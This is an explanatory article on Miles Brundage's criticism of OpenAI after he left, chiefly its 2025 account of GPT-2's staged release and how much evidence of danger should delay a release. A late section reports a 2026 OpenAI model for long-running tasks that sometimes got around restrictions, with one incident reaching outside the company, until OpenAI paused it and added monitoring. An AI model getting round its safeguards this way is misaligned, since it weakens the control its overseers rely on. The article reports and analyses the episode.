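# Miles Brundage's public criticism of OpenAI after his departure

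## Who is Miles Brundage, and why did he leave OpenAI?

Miles Brundage is an AI policy researcher who worked at OpenAI from 2018 until October 2024. He led its policy research for part of that time, and his last role was advising the company on how to prepare for much more capable AI. Since leaving, he has publicly criticised OpenAI, chiefly for its 2025 account of how it released GPT-2, an early language model, and for its plan to restructure as a more conventional for-profit business. He now directs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that wants outside auditors to check AI companies' safety claims.

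Before joining OpenAI, Brundage earned a doctorate in the human and social dimensions of science and technology at Arizona State University, did postdoctoral work at Oxford and spent some time at the US Department of Energy. OpenAI hired him as a research scientist on its policy team. He became Head of Policy Research and then Senior Advisor for AGI Readiness, advising the company's executives and board. Brundage wrote in *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next* that his teams started OpenAI's external red teaming, in which outsiders try to make a model misbehave before its release. He wrote that they also drove the first several system cards, which describe a model's risks and the tests OpenAI ran.

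Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work people do. OpenAI defines it as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. The models that might lead to AGI are very large sets of numbers called weights, which training adjusts a little at a time. Brundage compares them to knobs in his December 2024 post *Time's Up for AI Policy*. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model, and a company cannot take the weights back once it has published them.

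A developer has to decide how to release a model as well as whether to release it. In 2019, OpenAI used a staged release for GPT-2, publishing smaller versions first and larger ones later, and studying the effects in between. Brundage and six colleagues wrote OpenAI's February 2019 paper on GPT-2's policy implications, according to *End of an Era*, an article about his resignation in the newsletter *Obsolete*. Under its later policy, which it calls iterative deployment, OpenAI releases successive systems and uses what it learns from their use to make the next ones safer.

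### The departure post

Brundage announced his departure from OpenAI on Wednesday 23 October 2024 and left that Friday. In a long, mostly friendly post on his personal Substack, he gives three reasons for leaving and says he can't rank them.

One reason Brundage left was that he wanted more time and freedom to publish. He couldn't get to some subjects, and he thought work on some would have more effect if it came from outside the industry. OpenAI had become so prominent, and so many people reviewed its output from so many angles, that he found it hard to publish on everything he cared about. He had not always agreed with the company's stance on reviewing publications. He thought some limits were reasonable for a company, and had helped write several versions of OpenAI's rules, but the constraints had "become too much" for him.

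Press accounts described Brundage's complaint about publishing limits more harshly than he did. *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) reported him as saying that OpenAI had placed increasingly restrictive limits on his published research. Obsolete concluded that the company was policing his publications too harshly. Either may be true, but Brundage wrote neither. His wording doesn't make clear whether the rules got tighter or he had more to say that they didn't allow.

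He also wanted to be less biased, and for others to see him that way. He wrote that it is hard to be impartial about an organisation while working with its people every day, and that the public is right to be suspicious of policy ideas from companies with money at stake. He worried, too, that listeners tend to dismiss warnings that AI is improving very fast as hype when they come from someone in industry.

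Brundage also felt that much of his job was done. In his last role, he had come to think about both OpenAI's readiness to handle increasingly powerful AI and the world's readiness to manage it, which includes regulating OpenAI. He had already told the executives and the board a fair amount about what he saw as the gaps in the company's readiness, and he expected to do more for the world's readiness from outside.

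Most of the attention went to Brundage's view that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, and that the world isn't ready either. A frontier lab is a company building the most capable models. By "ready" he meant something like able to develop, deploy and govern increasingly capable AI safely, securely and beneficially. He disliked the term AGI because he thought it suggested a sharper line than there really is.

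The verdict is milder in context. Brundage did not think OpenAI's leadership would find it controversial. He treated whether the company and the world were on track to be ready in time as a separate question. He thought the answer depended on how safety and security culture developed, how regulation affected companies' incentives, and facts about the technology that nobody yet had. He called recent additions to OpenAI's board a step in the right direction, but considered the remaining gaps large enough to keep him working on AI policy for the rest of his career. OpenAI's statement to Meyer did not address whether its leadership shared his view. A spokesperson said the company was excited to learn from his work and confident that he would raise the quality of policymaking.

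He went on to recommend working at OpenAI in many or most cases, because few jobs offered most people as much influence over how AI turns out. He thought this was especially true of safety and security work, and of product and research jobs held by people willing to push for caution. His reason was that regulation settled so little that much of the decision-making was up to whoever worked at the company.

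OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team when Brundage left. The team's economic research group, led by Pamela Mishkin, had recently become a separate team and was moving under Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's new chief economist. The remaining staff would move to other teams, and some projects would go to a Mission Alignment team that Josh Achiam was building. This was the second such closure in six months. In May OpenAI had disbanded its Superalignment team, which researched how to make superintelligent systems safe. After Brundage left, at least one more policy researcher resigned, telling colleagues that with him gone and the AGI Readiness team dissolved, OpenAI no longer had an obvious place for that kind of work.

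### Protest or career move

Several safety researchers had left OpenAI that year, some of them angrily, and many readers took Brundage for another. Obsolete makes the fullest case for this view. It points out that he resigned shortly after reports that OpenAI meant to restructure, and that he had written in 2019 that the nonprofit status was part of what drew him there. It also quotes a reader on X who said that an adviser who has finished telling executives what to do has probably noticed that they aren't listening. An unhappy employee might still have a good reason to stay polite. Public condemnation puts pressure on a company, but it also scares off safety-minded people who would otherwise join, so it could do more harm than good if the leadership can still be persuaded.

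This last argument is clever but very hard to test, since a warm farewell fits it as well as a cold one would. Obsolete acknowledges that Brundage may have had few complaints. The evidence for the protest reading is mostly tone. Brundage's farewell message to staff is a little sharper than the public post. He told them that OpenAI "won't make the right decisions if we succumb to groupthink", that speaking up was an obligation, and that there was only so much time to improve the company's culture and processes. In the post, he wrote that companies and governments will not necessarily give AI safety and security enough attention by default, and added in brackets that this was not a comment about OpenAI specifically. He also wrote, without naming a company, that developers have a reason to cut corners when they expect others to do so and can't check. He argued against treating AI as a race between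 democracies and autocracies, a view that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had been promoting, though the passage does not mention Altman.

When Jan Leike, who had co-led the Superalignment team, left in May, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Five months later, Brundage said he was excited to see OpenAI "ramp up investment in safety culture and processes". Whether or not he had Leike's phrase in mind, a reader who knew it would have taken Brundage's sentence as disagreement with Leike.

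Meyer offers a more ordinary explanation. Over the years, Brundage's job had narrowed from testing methods and current governance questions to AGI alone, while OpenAI hired senior policy people with government backgrounds. Meyer guesses that these changes led Brundage to leave, and that losing the economics group to Chatterji may have finally prompted the decision. Brundage did not respond to Meyer's request for comment. The explanation fits the dates and doesn't depend on a dispute over safety.

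The dispute has continued in online discussion. One participant took Brundage at his word that he left for the reasons he stated, which did not include safety policy. Another agreed that the farewell post didn't cite safety policy, but thought his later blog posts were harsh enough about OpenAI to make the connection clear, while admitting that this was partly speculation. A third, who had also resigned from OpenAI, said that someone can leave because they don't trust the leadership without thinking the safety policies are bad. Brundage expressed neither view in October 2024. Judging by what he published then, "protest" is the wrong word for his departure, though he was plainly frustrated about publishing and thought the company had a lot left to do.

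### Money and independence

Brundage was still an employee when he published the post, and the chief executive had read a draft, so it is a poor guide to Brundage's harshest opinion of OpenAI. He thanks Altman, Mishkin and other OpenAI staff for comments on earlier versions, along with outsiders such as the economist Tyler Cowen and the AI accountability researcher Deb Raji. Asking for comments is normal, and nothing suggests that anyone made him remove anything.

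OpenAI had also offered to support whatever he did next with funding, free use of its models through its API, and early access to new models. It assured him that it would not ask to review his work before publication in return. Brundage said he appreciated the offer but had not decided whether to accept it. Accepting might compromise his independence or the appearance of it, but refusing would make it harder to stay close to the state of the art. He expected some people to call him too sympathetic to industry whatever he did, and others to dismiss him over his links to effective altruism, a movement he had often criticised.

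The public record only partly shows what became of the offer. Brundage co-founded AVERI in 2025 and launched it publicly in January 2026. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (Kahn, 2026) reported that it had raised $7.5 million towards a goal of $13 million, enough for 14 staff and two years of work. Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* lists donors including Halcyon Futures, Fathom, Coefficient Giving, the former Y Combinator president Geoff Ralston and the AI Underwriting Company, a specialist insurer. Neither OpenAI nor any other frontier developer is on the list, and no donor provides a majority of the money.

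Brundage wrote that AVERI had "been offered" the credits by Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab. Two weeks later, TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026), a summary of an interview, reported that AVERI was receiving credits from six unnamed developers but avoiding their cash. AVERI has therefore probably taken OpenAI's credits, though a second-hand summary is weak evidence. Neither account mentions early model access.

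Current and former employees of frontier companies, none of them executives, have also given money to AVERI. Brundage told Kahn that these are people who "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. Some presumably hold shares in the companies AVERI wants audited, which gives AVERI a tie to those companies, though a looser one than a donation from OpenAI would.

AVERI's purpose gives Brundage conflicting interests of his own. The institute wants to work out what good audits would look like and persuade insurers, investors, corporate customers and governments to demand them. It does not plan to become an auditing firm itself. It argues that companies should not audit themselves, so an example of a company getting its own history wrong is useful to it. But these audits would need deep access to information that companies keep private, and AVERI plans to run pilot projects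 with those companies, so it also has a reason to stay on speaking terms with them. Brundage traces the idea to his old job. He told Kahn he learned at OpenAI that companies work out the norms for themselves and "kind of write their own rules".

### Where the criticism appeared

Brundage's Substack focuses on AI policy rather than on attacking OpenAI. He listed twelve entries there between January and June 2025, and none has OpenAI in its title or subtitle. They cover the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, Vice President Vance's speech in Paris, the theft of model weights, and whether an international agency for AI could work.

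In the Substack's early months, Brundage's clearest judgement of OpenAI by name was in his departure post, which judged every other lab the same way. In *Time's Up for AI Policy*, written the day OpenAI announced its o3 model, he cited the company's models as evidence that superhuman AI was only a few years off. He concluded that governments should put security first, because nobody can govern AI if model weights leak or are stolen.

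Brundage's criticisms on the blog concern the whole AI industry and how to govern it, though OpenAI is an obvious example for all of them. *Some Very Important Things (That I Won't Be Working On This Year)*, published in February 2025, complained that AI companies had explained their technology badly. He knew of no company with evidence that its interface helped users judge when to rely on the output. He also wrote that companies don't have enough incentive to deal with all major risks, and that competition was making them cut corners. That May, *Why We Need to Think Bigger in AI Policy (Literally)* argued that policymakers should focus more on a company's overall safety and security practices and less on the properties of single AI systems.

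Brundage made his pointed remarks on X, where he writes short posts, usually in reaction to news. In a March 2025 post, he accused OpenAI of "rewriting history" about GPT-2, as Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*. He also used X to voice doubts about the company's restructuring.

His harshest comment came in 2026, after OpenAI agreed terms with the Pentagon for military use of its models while its rival Anthropic was in dispute with the department. An article on Techyes quotes him as writing on X that employees' "default assumption here should unfortunately be that OpenAI caved", and that it had "screwed Anthropic" while presenting the deal as something else. He based this on what outside lawyers and the Pentagon were saying, and meant it as what employees should assume until they learned otherwise. He did not claim inside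 knowledge of the terms. Even so, he was far more critical than in October 2024, when he was advising people to work at OpenAI.

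## Did OpenAI misdescribe its staged release of GPT-2?

OpenAI misdescribed its motive, which is the main point in dispute. In March 2025 it attributed its caution over GPT-2 to an old belief that AGI would arrive in a sudden jump. Brundage, who had worked on the release, replied that this belief had nothing to do with it. His objection is easier to check than most of his criticisms because OpenAI published its reasons in 2019, in texts he helped to write, and those texts support him. OpenAI has a better case on a smaller point, that the release was partly practice for more powerful systems.

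### What OpenAI released, and when

GPT-2 is a language model trained on 8 million web pages to predict the next word in a text. Its largest version has 1.5 billion parameters, or weights. OpenAI announced it on 14 February 2019 in a post now headed *Better language models and their implications*. The company published a technical paper and a version with about a twelfth of the parameters, but withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the dataset. Brundage co-wrote the post, and his name comes first on the update that OpenAI added in May.

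The February post did not promise that the larger versions would follow. OpenAI called its decision an experiment and undertook only to discuss the strategy in public six months later. It introduced the term "staged release" in the May update. By the end of the year it had published four sizes:

| Date in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI published with the model |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | Technical paper and code for generating text |
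| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes and a simple detector of GPT-2 text |
| August | 774 million | A report on the release and a template agreement for sharing models |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | An updated report and a stronger detector |

OpenAI first gave the sizes of the three smaller models as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters and later restated them. The exact date of the last release comes from The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019). Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues wrote the report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), which lists its authors in descending order of contribution, with Brundage second.

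Between stages, OpenAI shared larger versions with outside researchers, including a Cornell team that studied whether people believed the model's output. In one test, 72% of one group of readers found hand-picked GPT-2 news stories credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. OpenAI wrote in August that results like these made it more cautious. By November, the Cornell team had given three model sizes credibility scores of 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of ten, from smallest to largest. OpenAI took the small gap between the top two as a reason to release the largest.

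Terrorism researchers at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing, and found that it could then produce propaganda for each ideology. This was a reason to hold the model back, but OpenAI went ahead with the release because it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, while admitting that it could not know of every threat. A group at the University of Oregon was studying bias in GPT-2, and another at the University of Texas at Austin was studying the detection of its text.

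### The charge of hype

Many researchers thought OpenAI was being cautious for show. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, described the reaction among academic language researchers as largely negative. Some said that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to keep it back except to get media attention. The Next Web thought the model was "pretty cool" and the fuss "kind of boring". OpenAI had also given a few news outlets a demonstration version, according to Nolan, which can't have helped. (Nolan writes that a partial version came out "eventually". In fact the smallest model came out with the announcement.)

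Part of the dispute was about what counts as new. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* pointed out that most critics in the field did not deny the improvement, but objected that GPT-2's algorithm resembled those of models already published and that the gains came from more data and computing power. This is a reasonable complaint about scientific credit, but it has little bearing on misuse, because a spammer can use a model whether or not its algorithm is original.

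Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, suggests that the hostility arose because a lab that calls its model dangerously capable is also claiming a breakthrough. University researchers already thought that company labs took too much credit, and many heard the warning as a boast. Shevlane interviewed 42 people in AI research between 2019 and 2021, including OpenAI staff, and their recollections suggest that OpenAI's worry was sincere. One senior employee, whom he calls Cameron, remembered colleagues urging the company not to release the model before the November 2018 midterm elections. Cameron also said that OpenAI wanted to frame the public discussion before Google did. So OpenAI did want attention, at least partly for the question of how to publish such models.

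Critics also said that withholding GPT-2 was pointless because others would soon copy it, and they were partly right. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model, though none had yet published a full-size version. A student in Munich dropped his plan to publish a copy after talking to researchers, while another group released a similar model partly to show that it could be done. OpenAI had acknowledged in February that others could reproduce its results, and had claimed only that its strategy would limit how many did so at first and allow more time for discussion.

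### OpenAI's account in 2025

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* begins by explaining how the company changed its mind about AGI. OpenAI writes that it used to expect a single moment when its systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. On that view, developers can learn little from today's systems about the one that matters, so all they can do is practise for it by treating weak systems with far more caution than they seem to need. OpenAI gives its initial decision not to release GPT-2 as an example.

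OpenAI now sees the first AGI as one point along a series of increasingly useful systems, and bases its case for iterative deployment on that view. It argues that early releases give society time to adapt, and that when AI progress is continuous, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

The case for iterative deployment would be much the same without the GPT-2 example. But the example links OpenAI's best-known act of restraint to a theory the company has abandoned, and a reader who accepts that link will probably conclude that the restraint was a mistake too.

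Brundage replied on X, praising the "bulk" of OpenAI's page but objecting to its history of GPT-2. He said the release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment and foreshadowed it. He added that OpenAI had published the model incrementally and shared lessons at each step, and that many security experts had thanked it for its caution. "None of it", he wrote, depended on thinking of AGI as discontinuous. He also worried that the passage made concerns look alarmist unless danger was imminent, which is a separate issue from whether the history was right.

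### The reasons OpenAI gave in 2019

OpenAI's February post named four malicious uses of models like GPT-2: writing misleading news articles, impersonating people online, automating abusive or fake social media posts, and automating spam and phishing. It also mentioned biased language. None of these harms requires anything close to AGI, and the post doesn't mention AGI or a sudden jump in ability. It does quote the OpenAI Charter, the company's 2018 statement of principles, which concerns AGI, but the quoted sentence says only that safety and security concerns will reduce what OpenAI publishes. OpenAI added that it expected such concerns might "grow over time", which, if anything, suggests a gradual view.

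The main text of *Release Strategies* does not mention AGI either. Solaiman and colleagues sort potential abusers by skill, from curious amateurs through competent programmers to state-sponsored groups, and consider what each could do with a text generator. They staged the release because larger models tend to write more reliably coherent text, so OpenAI could "use findings from smaller models to inform the actions taken with larger ones". They also hoped the delay would give the public time to adapt. Both ideas reappear in OpenAI's 2025 description of iterative deployment, so GPT-2 is an odd example of the approach that iterative deployment replaced.

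Outsiders understood the release the same way. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a 2021 Stanford report, described it as an attempt to buy time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adjust to large language models. Shevlane traces the thinking behind it to a 2018 report on the malicious use of AI, with Brundage as first author, which discussed whether researchers should sometimes delay publication for security reasons. Shevlane distinguishes this concern from the older fear of a superintelligent system acting against its makers' wishes. With malicious use, a person supplies the bad intention, so even a fairly weak system can do harm.

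The evidence also supports Brundage's claim that OpenAI shared lessons during the release. OpenAI published data, detection results or findings at every stage after the first, and its November decision drew on Cornell's credibility scores. Only Brundage's own account supports his claim that security experts thanked OpenAI.

Public documents can't show what everyone at OpenAI privately believed in 2019. Some staff may have expected AGI to come suddenly, and that may have made them more willing to hold a model back. Brundage also isn't neutral, since he helped make the decision that OpenAI's page portrays as excessively cautious. But OpenAI offers no evidence from 2019 for its account, and the reasons it published at the time are enough to explain the staged release.

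### Practice for later systems

The best evidence for OpenAI's account is that its staff saw GPT-2 as a rehearsal. The February post called the decision an experiment and said that the AI community would eventually need to deal with publication norms. Cameron told Shevlane that withholding the model was "also a symbolic thing", and another member of the policy team agreed that it had some symbolism. Cameron reasoned that the field had to start changing its norms while doing so would still "seem like a big joke", or it would not be ready to change them five years later, when it mattered.

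That is quite close to treating today's systems with outsized caution as practice. OpenAI's behaviour in November 2019 also fits the description. Other developers had released larger language models since August, so holding back the last version of GPT-2 no longer protected much. OpenAI said it had kept to its staged plan in order to give the community a complete "test case", which it hoped would help the developers of future powerful models.

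But Cameron wanted to practise because progress was already fast and getting faster. Someone who expects steadily stronger systems has as much reason to prepare as someone who expects a jump, and arguably more, because each practice run will resemble the next real release. The people who did the practising don't seem to have shared the view on OpenAI's page that practice makes sense mainly if AGI is discontinuous.

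The caution did not look so outsized to them either. Cameron recalled GPT-2 as "a very significant qualitative advance" and remembered being startled by the fake news about Theresa May and Brexit that it generated on a laptop in an airport. OpenAI's page describes the caution as out of proportion, which is close to what its critics said in 2019, but OpenAI wrote the page knowing that little had gone wrong.

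Jack Clark, who co-wrote the February post, has had second thoughts for a different reason. In 2024 he warned against using imagined future risks to justify present policy, according to a summary by the blogger Simon Willison. He still supported the post's recommendation that governments monitor the effects of AI more systematically. His warning is about acting too early on a forecast, which people can do whether they expect sudden or gradual change.

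### Published weights and hosted products

Brundage overstates the match when he calls the GPT-2 release "100% consistent" with iterative deployment. OpenAI can change, restrict or switch off ChatGPT because it runs the product on its own computers, but it published GPT-2's weights for anyone to download and could not take them back. What it learned from releasing one size could therefore affect only its decisions about the sizes it had not yet released.

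The stages were also versions of a single model family, and OpenAI had trained all four sizes before it published the smallest. It could use the lessons from each stage to change when it released a model, what warnings it attached and what detection tools it supplied, but not how it built GPT-2. Iterative deployment is supposed to improve the next system as well as its release, so Brundage's other word, "foreshadowed", is more accurate.

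A recent case shows how much more a developer can do when it keeps control of its model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. The model failed in ways that the company's tests had not caught, so OpenAI paused access. It then built new tests, improved the model's alignment, added monitoring and restored limited access. OpenAI credits iterative deployment for the experience. If the company had already published the weights, it could still have written the new tests, but it could not have paused access.

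Withholding a model's weights restricts access only if nobody leaks them. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, intending to release the weights later. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts that someone leaked them 12 days after the hosted release.

Part of the GPT-2 release did resemble a hosted product. OpenAI's partners worked with the larger models under a legal agreement, through a secure interface, or both. The standard agreement barred them from passing the model on and required a progress report every four weeks. It also gave OpenAI 30 days to review a paper for safety before its authors submitted it, and ended automatically with the evaluation period. This arrangement let OpenAI learn about the 1.5-billion-parameter model without giving up control of it.

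The writer Zvi Mowshowitz defends the 2019 caution along these lines in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. He notes that critics wanted OpenAI to release the full model immediately, when nobody knew what its effects would be. The effects turned out to be negligible, but he thinks the point of iterative deployment is to find that out while the developer can still turn the model off. OpenAI could still turn off the versions it shared with partners, but not the ones it had published.

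Mowshowitz also distinguishes open from closed iterative deployment, and argues that a developer can responsibly move much faster with the closed kind because it has better options if something goes wrong. This distinction may explain OpenAI's caution more simply than any theory of AGI does. In 2019 OpenAI was deciding whether to release weights that it could never take back, whereas ChatGPT was a service it could withdraw.

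### Two wordings of the GPT-2 passage

The passage exists in two versions. In the one Mowshowitz quotes, the discontinuous view leads to treating current systems with caution "disproportionate to their apparent power", and OpenAI says it took this approach "when we didn't release the model". On its page, OpenAI now writes of "outsized caution" and says it "initially didn't release" GPT-2. This version, which looks newer, also describes the caution as the source of safety lessons, while the one Mowshowitz quotes presents it only as a result of expecting a jump.

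The present wording is a little more accurate and kinder to the people who made the decision. "Initially" allows for OpenAI's release of the full model nine months later, and "outsized" is milder than "disproportionate". But both versions attribute the decision to the discontinuous view of AGI, and Brundage disputes that attribution.

There is no evidence that the change was a concession to Brundage. Nolan was already quoting "outsized caution" on 7 March 2025, in the article that reported Brundage's objection. The text Mowshowitz quotes differs from the present page in other places. The principle now called "Community effort", for instance, is "Shared Responsibility" in his copy. This looks more like general editing than a correction about GPT-2, but OpenAI's page has no revision note, so the reason for the change remains unknown.

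OpenAI did not respond to Nolan's request for comment on the criticism, and Brundage declined to add to what he had posted. The company's page still gives GPT-2 as its example of its former approach.

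## How much evidence of danger should a company need before holding a model back?

Brundage's other complaint about OpenAI's March 2025 page concerned future models. He wrote on X that OpenAI seemed to be setting up a burden of proof under which people worried about a model would need "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers", and without it the company would "just keep shipping". He called this "a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI systems". He added that if he still worked at OpenAI, he would be asking what it hoped to achieve by "pooh-poohing caution in such a lopsided way", as Nolan reported.

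Brundage is right that when the possible harm is much larger than what would be lost by waiting, a company should wait even if the evidence of danger is well short of overwhelming. It is less clear that OpenAI had adopted the opposite principle, and much of its page suggests that it hadn't.

### What OpenAI wrote about acting early

Brundage wrote only that it "feels as if" OpenAI was setting up such a burden "in this section", the one about GPT-2. The rest of the page can't refute a claim limited to that section, but it helps show whether OpenAI held this view generally. In Nolan's stronger paraphrase, the company leans towards release unless the evidence of immediate danger is "incontrovertible", a word Brundage didn't use.

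Further down, OpenAI writes that the best time to act is "before risks fully materialize", and that it wants to develop safeguards against dangers that aren't yet causing harm. It warns that lessons from earlier models may not hold for later ones. It also accepts that a future model's risks might be unacceptable despite the benefits, in which case it might run the model only in a constrained environment, limit it to trusted users, or release things the model had made but not the model itself. These plans would be of little use to a company that always waited for overwhelming evidence.

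But a company can start work on a safeguard years ahead and still release the model on schedule with the safeguard half finished. OpenAI's remarks about early action are mostly about starting the work, and its passage on unacceptable risks promises to try to reduce them so that people can have the model's benefits. OpenAI doesn't explain whether it leans toward releasing a model or holding it back when the tests are inconclusive. For its release criteria, it refers readers to its Preparedness Framework, a separate document that sets out which safeguards each dangerous capability requires.

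The best argument for Brundage's reading is that GPT-2 is the only model on the page that OpenAI describes holding back, and OpenAI presents that decision as a product of outdated thinking. An employee with doubts about a launch might well be influenced more by that example than by the general principles.

### Why a justified delay usually looks needless

Suppose, in an illustration that is not Brundage's own, that delaying a model causes a loss of 1 unit, that the feared harm would cause a loss of 100, and that the delay would prevent the harm completely. If the chance of harm is *p*, releasing the model causes an average loss of 100 × *p*, so holding it back is better when *p* is above 1%.

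Delay is therefore the right decision at a 2% chance of disaster. Over 100 such cases, the company would lose 100 units to delays and avoid, on average, two disasters that would have lost it 200 units in total. But in about 98 of those cases, nothing would have gone wrong without the delay, and critics would say the company had panicked. A company that judged each delay by what happened afterwards would learn to stop delaying and would be worse off.

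GPT-2's apparent harmlessness is weak evidence about whether OpenAI was right to hold it back in 2019. The model would have turned out harmless 98% of the time if the chance of serious harm had been 2%, and 99.9% of the time if it had been 0.1%. We can hardly distinguish these cases from one harmless release, even though the delay was worthwhile only at the higher risk. The outcome is stronger evidence against the view that serious harm was likely. A long run of harmless releases would also be better evidence. If each carried a 2% risk, the chance of 100 in a row going well would be about 13%, and of 200 in a row about 2%.

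The outcome is much more informative about other models of GPT-2's strength. The full model has been public since November 2019, and *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) reports that by 2024 anyone could train a comparable one for around $20. If such models could do great damage, somebody would probably have used one to do it by now, so holding one back today would be pointless. This reasoning doesn't apply to a far more capable model, which could do more harm and might be more likely to do it.

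This arithmetic is weak because people can choose numbers to suit their conclusion. Someone who puts the harm at 10,000 will hold a model back over a 0.01% chance, which is too small for anyone to measure. Someone who puts the loss from delay at 20 will require a 20% chance of a harm of 100 before holding it back. OpenAI also bears much of the cost of a delay in lost sales, while most of the harm would fall on other people, so the company has a reason to set its threshold too high.

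### The case for release

One argument for a higher threshold is that delay has a bigger downside than it seems to, because a company learns things from real use that it can't learn any other way. Brundage made this argument himself as first-listed author of OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), which he wrote with seven colleagues, including Leike and Mishkin. The paper covers OpenAI's first two years of offering GPT-3 as a hosted service.

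OpenAI had prepared for misleading political content and malicious software. It later caught hundreds of actors misusing GPT-3 in many other ways, some of which it hadn't predicted and others that were more common than it had expected. These included spamming people about dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies.

As a safeguard, OpenAI capped the length of the model's output because past influence operations had relied on people writing long misleading articles. A pilot study found that the cap had little effect on how often users broke the rules, and the company came to think short posts might be the greater risk. More time in the lab probably wouldn't have revealed this, and a company that delays a release may spend the time guarding against the wrong thing.

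But OpenAI learned these lessons by starting cautiously. It opened GPT-3 to a small group, reviewed what customers wanted to do with it, limited how much they could use it, and dropped the waiting list only when it was more confident of catching misuse. Brundage and his colleagues also noted that some models benefit more than others from study before deployment. A company can correct the kind of misuse they found after it happens, for example by closing a spammer's account, but it might not get that chance if a model helped someone build a weapon. Brundage's position in 2025 is consistent with this, because a company can learn from use and still hold a model back on modest evidence.

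Jack Clark's second thoughts about GPT-2 are a harder challenge for those who favor caution. Clark, who had moved to Anthropic by 2024, argued that people who understand AI may be right about what will eventually happen, but have "a poor record" of judging when, on what scale and how badly. He compared them to investors who are right about the market but run out of money before it moves their way. This is a problem for the arithmetic above, because both the 1% and the 100 are forecasts.

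But Clark was mainly worried about governments. In the passages that Willison quotes, he calls policy "a ratchet" because governments rarely give up powers, so people should be very careful about granting one based on a prediction. A company that delays its own model can reverse that decision the next week. Also, someone who can't judge the severity of a harm may be underestimating it. Clark's warning is therefore a better argument against early legislation than against a cautious release.

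### Who shared Brundage's objection

Only some of the outsiders who criticised OpenAI's page made the same point as Brundage. *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* comes closest. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, published it as one author's opinion. Under the heading "Reversed burden of proof", the author argues that if a company is building something far more intelligent than people, doesn't know how to control it and thinks it could cause extinction, the company has to show that this won't happen. The author compares OpenAI's appeals to scientific uncertainty with advertisements for tobacco in 1954 and by Mobil in 1997, which used gaps in the science to play down a product's harm.

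MIRI's author applies the argument to OpenAI's plans for alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. OpenAI hopes that more capable AI will help solve it, but admits that this is "not yet proven". The author replies that nobody knows whether a model that can solve alignment would arrive before one that can cause a catastrophe, so OpenAI should prove its assumption first. This goes well beyond Brundage's complaint about the standard for acting on concerns. The author wants companies to stop racing to build superintelligence, whereas Brundage had been recommending jobs at OpenAI five months earlier.

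Mowshowitz also agrees with Brundage about the lesson of GPT-2. He fears that anyone who decides OpenAI was being silly in 2019 will react too late next time, because AI is improving exponentially and its visible effects lag behind. He thought most of OpenAI's document was very good, and he supports iterative deployment for now, provided that the company uses it partly "to figure out when to stop". One of his disagreements with OpenAI is over sudden changes in what AI can do. He thinks several have already happened, plausibly including GPT-3, GPT-4 and the reasoning model o1, and that a future one could make existing safety methods fail just as failure becomes more dangerous. If he is right, one model's good safety record is weak evidence that the next will be safe.

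Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, shared Brundage's suspicion about the page's purpose. He told Nolan that OpenAI seemed to be offering "potential future justifications" for departing from its past safety standards, and that it hadn't shown the new standards to be better. This also puts a burden of proof on OpenAI, but for changing its standards rather than for releasing a particular model. Trager added a technical point that Brundage had not made, that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and the changes small, and that some of OpenAI's new systems could be very different from earlier ones.

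Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI's risks to humanity, would also put the burden on the company, but he attacked the method Brundage was defending. He called OpenAI's approach "reckless experimenting on the public" and worried that gradual rollouts expose people to harmful capabilities before the company has dealt with them. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University, thought the page was marketing and an excuse to "dump stuff in the real world" without first testing it properly in isolation. He also doubts that anyone can ever align the kind of AI OpenAI builds, a much broader claim than any in Brundage's posts.

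### What OpenAI did in 2026

OpenAI's later decisions are a better guide to its standard of evidence than one passage on a web page. In 2026 it paused one model and cancelled the release of another, in both cases without overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

The pause involved the model for long-running tasks that OpenAI described in July. Earlier models had tended to stop when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying and sometimes found a way around it. OpenAI halted internal use because of incidents like these, none of which it described as a catastrophe. When it later replayed some of the same situations with new safeguards, they caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the missed ones to be minor. Several weeks after restoring limited access, it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards.

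OpenAI concluded that the experience had "reinforced the value of iterative deployment", since no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do. That is partly fair, because limited use exposed the problem while the company could still stop it. But at least one of the incidents during internal use had effects outside OpenAI. A developer that expects its tests to miss things also has a good reason to widen access slowly, and the episode supports that conclusion at least as well as it supports OpenAI's.

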